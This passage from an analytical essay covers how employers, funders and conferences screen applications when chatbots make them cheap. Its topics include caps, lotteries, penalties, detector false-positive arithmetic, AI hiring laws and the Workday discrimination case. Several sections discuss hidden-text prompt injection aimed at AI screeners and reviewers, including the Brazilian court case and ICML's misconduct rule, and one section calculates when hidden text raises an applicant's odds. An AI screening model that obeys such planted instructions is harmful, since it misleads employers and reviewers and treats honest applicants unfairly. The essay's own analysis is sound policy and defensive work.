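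The European Research Council makes people with low scores wait before they can apply again. Munger reports in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the council has lengthened the wait, even for people who applied before the change. The council explained that it had to reduce the number of applications, but didn't mention AI. Unlike NIH's cap, the wait affects people who apply only once a year. The "la Caixa" Foundation has a similar one-year ban for proposals that fail its AI check.

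A waiting period reduces the number of applications, but it may exclude the wrong people. The British reviewers in Thelwall and colleagues' study agreed only weakly with one another, so a good proposal can get a low score through bad luck. Waiting a year or more also does more harm to a researcher whose contract is about to end than to a professor with a permanent job.

### Lotteries

If reviewers can't tell the good proposals apart, a funder could choose among them by lottery. This would save the effort of ranking them and give unknown researchers the same chance as famous ones. Excellent proposals would lose the most, since they would have no better chance than adequate ones.

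The fall in the share of weak applications makes this drawback worse. If only 5% fall below the threshold, a lottery among the rest would include nearly everyone. A lottery also rewards people for sending more applications. If each entry has a 10% chance, someone who submits six has a 47% chance of winning at least once. Chatbots make extra entries easy to write, so a funder that uses a lottery also needs a strict limit on entries, preferably one per person.

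### Judging people instead of proposals

Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders give less weight to proposals and more to the records of applicants and their teams. AI could help by comparing applicants' publications and collaborations, and by checking whether their records support their claims. A record of finished research takes longer to produce than a proposal. But RoRI acknowledges that such a system could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage early-career researchers and less prestigious institutions. Newcomers to Freelancer.com face the same disadvantage.

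Interviews and work samples give newcomers a better chance, because they test what a person can do now. None of the studies of Freelancer.com, grants or admissions tested either as a replacement for written applications. The main problem is the time they take. Interviewing 1,000 applicants for half an hour each would take 500 hours, so an employer can usually interview only a few, often chosen by their résumés. Interviews also favour confident speakers, and may be harder for people who are working in a second language or can't get time off.

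A work sample is closer to the job, but if applicants complete it at home, a chatbot can help with that too. Supervising them prevents this but creates other problems, such as travel and unpaid hours, which are hardest on people with little money or with children to look after. An employer could pay a few finalists for a short supervised task, but that would not help applicants the software had already ranked too low.

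## Penalties, secrecy and the rights of applicants

Caps and waiting periods restrict all applicants, whether or not they tried to game the system. To deter the people who did, search engines kept their ranking criteria secret and could demote a site without warning. Employers, funders and conferences can use both methods, but penalties deter a job applicant less than a website owner, mistakes do more harm, and several laws limit what an employer may keep secret.

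### What an applicant can lose

J.C. Penney wanted search traffic every day and lost visitors for as long as Google demoted its pages, so it had a reason to clean up its links. A job applicant, however, may deal with an employer only once. The usual penalty for hidden text is rejection, which most applicants would have faced anyway.

Suppose an honest application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview. Hidden text raises the chance to 8%, unless the employer finds it and rejects the applicant. Hidden text therefore improves the applicant's chances as long as the employer finds less than 37.5% of it, because 62.5% of 8% is 5%. For a weaker applicant, whose chance rises from 1% to 4%, it helps unless the employer finds at least 75%. The threat of rejection is therefore less likely to deter weaker applicants, who have more reason to cheat.

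Longer penalties deter more, and they are easier to impose on researchers because researchers submit work to the same conferences and funders for years under their own names. Research institutions can impose serious penalties, such as the "la Caixa" Foundation's one-year ban and Agarwal and colleagues' rejection of 497 papers at ICML.

An employer could also ban someone from applying again, but that person could still apply elsewhere. A software vendor, however, could enforce a ban across all its customers. Workday, a large hiring software company, serves more than 11,500 organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If a vendor of that size shared a list of offenders with its customers, one false alarm could shut an honest applicant out of thousands of workplaces.

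Employers mostly decide for themselves how to treat hidden text, and some recruiters reject anyone they catch. In *AI Prompt Injections*, the law firm Mintz advises employers to flag invisible text, teach staff when to escalate a suspicious file and keep people involved in decisions, but it recommends no particular penalty. Mintz also describes the hidden skills and work histories in real résumés as fabricated, although the study of nearly 200,000 résumés didn't check whether they were true. An employer who took this literally would treat applicants as frauds even if the skills they hid were genuine.

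Penalties can be harsher outside hiring. Mintz reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for putting white text in a petition to instruct the court's AI not to challenge it.

### When the writer didn't mean to cheat

In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML said that hiding instructions in a paper with the intent to obtain a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden reviewers to use language models for their reviews, but it said this doesn't excuse the author, just as offering a reviewer a bribe is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. ICML accepts hidden instructions that only detect the use of language models.

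The comparison with bribery fits an author who wrote the instruction, but a rule based on intent requires someone to establish what the author intended. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* (radiologyai) reports that some academics saw the technical steps needed to hide text as proof of malicious intent, while others saw a misguided protest against careless reviewers.

Penalties can also affect people who had no warning or took no part. Philosophy News quotes an author whose paper a conference rejected because it contained a hidden instruction, although the conference's policies didn't explicitly ban such instructions. The author had added it without consulting the co-authors, but the rejection affected them too.

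Résumé templates make intent harder to judge, because an applicant may download one that already contains hidden text and never see it. The wording can help show whether the applicant added the text. A passage copied from the employer's own advertisement is unlikely to have come with a template, but a general list of office skills could have.

An employer can avoid the question of intent by deleting the hidden text and judging the rest of the résumé. Google made a similar choice in 2016, when it began ignoring bad links instead of demoting the sites they led to. Deletion removes the advantage without harming applicants whose hidden text came from a template. It also means applicants risk nothing by trying the trick, so the software has to find nearly all the hidden text. But the threat of rejection was a weak deterrent anyway, so an employer loses little by dropping it.

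The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, avoids relying on suspicion in a different way. In response to complaints about AI-written text at its 2026 conference, ICLR said it would use detectors only to choose which papers and reviews senior organizers should check. Because detectors make mistakes, it would reject a paper only if an organizer found concrete evidence, such as a made-up reference. Made-up references break the conference's rules whoever wrote them, so ICLR doesn't have to prove that AI did. Reviewers who post false claims can have their own papers rejected.

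### Sixteen honest applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them, roughly the 1% that researchers have found in practice, have manipulated their résumés with hidden text. Suppose also that a detector catches all 100 and that 86.1% of its flags are correct, as Zhang and colleagues estimated for their rule-based detector. It flags about 116 résumés (100/0.861), of which 16 belong to honest applicants. Those 16 are only about one in 600 of the honest applicants, but about one in seven of the people flagged.

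The proportion of flagged applicants who are innocent depends on how many people cheat. If only 20 of the 10,000 had manipulated their résumés and the detector still flagged 16 honest ones, it would be 44%. Rejecting everyone the detector flags therefore becomes less fair as cheating becomes rarer, even if the detector works as well as before.

Even a small error rate can affect many applications. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that people suing Workday, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024. A detector that wrongly flagged 16 in every 10,000 applications would wrongly flag about 570,000 of them.

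An applicant wrongly rejected for hidden text may never learn the reason and so can't correct the mistake. Wrongly blocking an e-mail usually does much less harm, because the recipient can still find it in the spam folder.

Employers made more than 27 million offers through Workday's software in 2024, or about one for every 13 applications. If the 16 honest applicants had average chances, rejecting them all would deprive them of roughly one job offer in total. The employer would hardly notice, because it would hire someone else. A mail provider has more reason to correct its mistakes, since its own customers lose the messages.

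Checking the flags takes little time by comparison. At two minutes each, a recruiter could look at all 116 flagged résumés in under four hours. They could recognize many accidents and ask the applicants about the rest.

### What employers have to tell applicants

Several laws require employers to tell applicants something about automated screening, but as of December 2026 the most demanding rules have not yet taken full effect.

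The European Union's AI Act treats AI for employment and education as high-risk. The main duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some universities, must comply by August 2030.

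The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organization using the system must provide the explanation, even if a person was involved in the decision. It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone the right, but it postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the vendor's duty to supply the information an employer would need for an explanation. An employer who received a request today could argue that no hiring system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

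An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people rights when software alone makes a significant decision about them. A filter that automatically rejects everyone without a work permit makes such a decision. If a recruiter opens only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked files, it is less certain that the other 950 applicants have these rights, because a person decided where to stop.

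New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), who then headed the city agency that enforces it, testified that employers must have any automated hiring tool audited for bias within one year of its use and publish information about the audit. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, adds that employers must notify candidates at least ten business days in advance, and that fines run from $500 to $1,500. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

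The audits reveal little about how a tool scores people. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that they measure only whether outcomes differ by race and gender. An employer could therefore pass an audit with a tool that disadvantages older or disabled applicants, or one that anyone can game.

Enforcement has also been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city agency had found one.

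Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Colorado passed an AI law that would have gone further, but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

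Colorado's new law no longer requires annual impact assessments or a general duty of care, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports, but violations can cost up to $20,000 each. Employers will have to give notice before using screening software, keep records for three years and explain decisions in plain language, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. Rejected applicants will be able to correct false personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. But they can't sue under the law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and many industries are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy organization EPIC.

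### The case against Workday

Applicants in the United States can also sue under older discrimination laws. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its software. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that some of the plaintiffs' rejections allegedly came within hours. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

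In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other older applicants to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants to different employers differently. The court replied that the applicants shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

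The plaintiffs need figures for different groups to support a claim of disparate impact, and they have had trouble getting them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday could publicly mention its bias testing without giving up this protection. They advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests too. The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data.

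In June, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs' claims under California law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the same three lawyers, explains that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

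The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked the court to break up the existing group suing over age discrimination. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

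Workday argues, according to Bot Mutiny, that employers make the decisions and that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It adds that plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The comparison between employers is weak evidence for Workday. On the 2024 figures, about 12 of every 13 applications did not lead to an offer, so most applicants would report rejection or silence even if the software had lowered their chances. A useful comparison would need the rates at which people of different ages advanced, with and without the features, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger,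 but it also shows how secrecy affects applicants, who can't easily prove that software scored them if nobody told them. Notices and records like those Colorado will require would help settle such questions.

Private lawsuits also matter more than they did when the case began. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered two federal agencies to stop using disparate impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had supported Mobley earlier in the case.

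### Should employers publish their criteria?

Search companies kept their criteria secret because sites would otherwise optimize for them. Job applicants could do the same. If an employer announced that its software gives higher scores to applications containing the phrase "stakeholder management", most applicants would soon include it. Opponents of secrecy usually reply that it fails anyway, because criteria leak and insiders learn them first. Disclosure also has benefits.

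Disclosing a screening requirement helps honest applicants whom the software underrates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants can use Excel, but only 60 of them mention it by name, and the software rejects everyone who doesn't. If the employer announces the requirement, the other 40 add the word, but so do 90 people who can't use Excel. The software then passes 190 people, 100 of them qualified, where before it passed 60, all qualified. If the employer gives everyone who passes a supervised ten-minute test, the tests take about 32 hours and identify all 100. If it relies on the résumés alone, disclosure lowers the qualified share of its list from 100% to about 53%.

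Disclosure can also expose bad proxies. An employer that had to admit to filtering out people with long employment gaps might have to defend the rule to someone who had been caring for a sick relative. Some applicants would then hide their gaps, but the employer would lose little if gaps are a poor guide to ability. Disclosure does the most damage to a proxy that predicts quality well but is easy to fake, such as careful tailoring of applications before chatbots. It does little damage to a requirement the employer can check, such as a nursing licence.

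So the value of disclosure depends on what the employer reveals:

| Information | Where these laws require it | Value to an honest applicant | Value to someone gaming the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| That software screens applications | New York City and Illinois; Colorado from January 2027 | Knows to use a layout the software can read | Small |
| Qualities the software assesses | New York City | Can mention relevant experience | Moderate |
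| Pass rates by race and gender | New York City | Evidence for a complaint | None |
| Reasons for a rejection | Colorado from January 2027; EU probably from December 2027 | Can correct a mistake | Moderate for people who apply again |
| Exact weights and cut-offs | Nowhere | Small | Large |

None of these laws requires an employer to reveal the information that would most help applicants game its screening. The case for secrecy is strongest for the checks that catch cheating, since a conference that published the phrases it had planted in each paper would catch nobody. An employer can tell applicants which skills it wants, and that it looks for hidden text, without explaining how its detector works.
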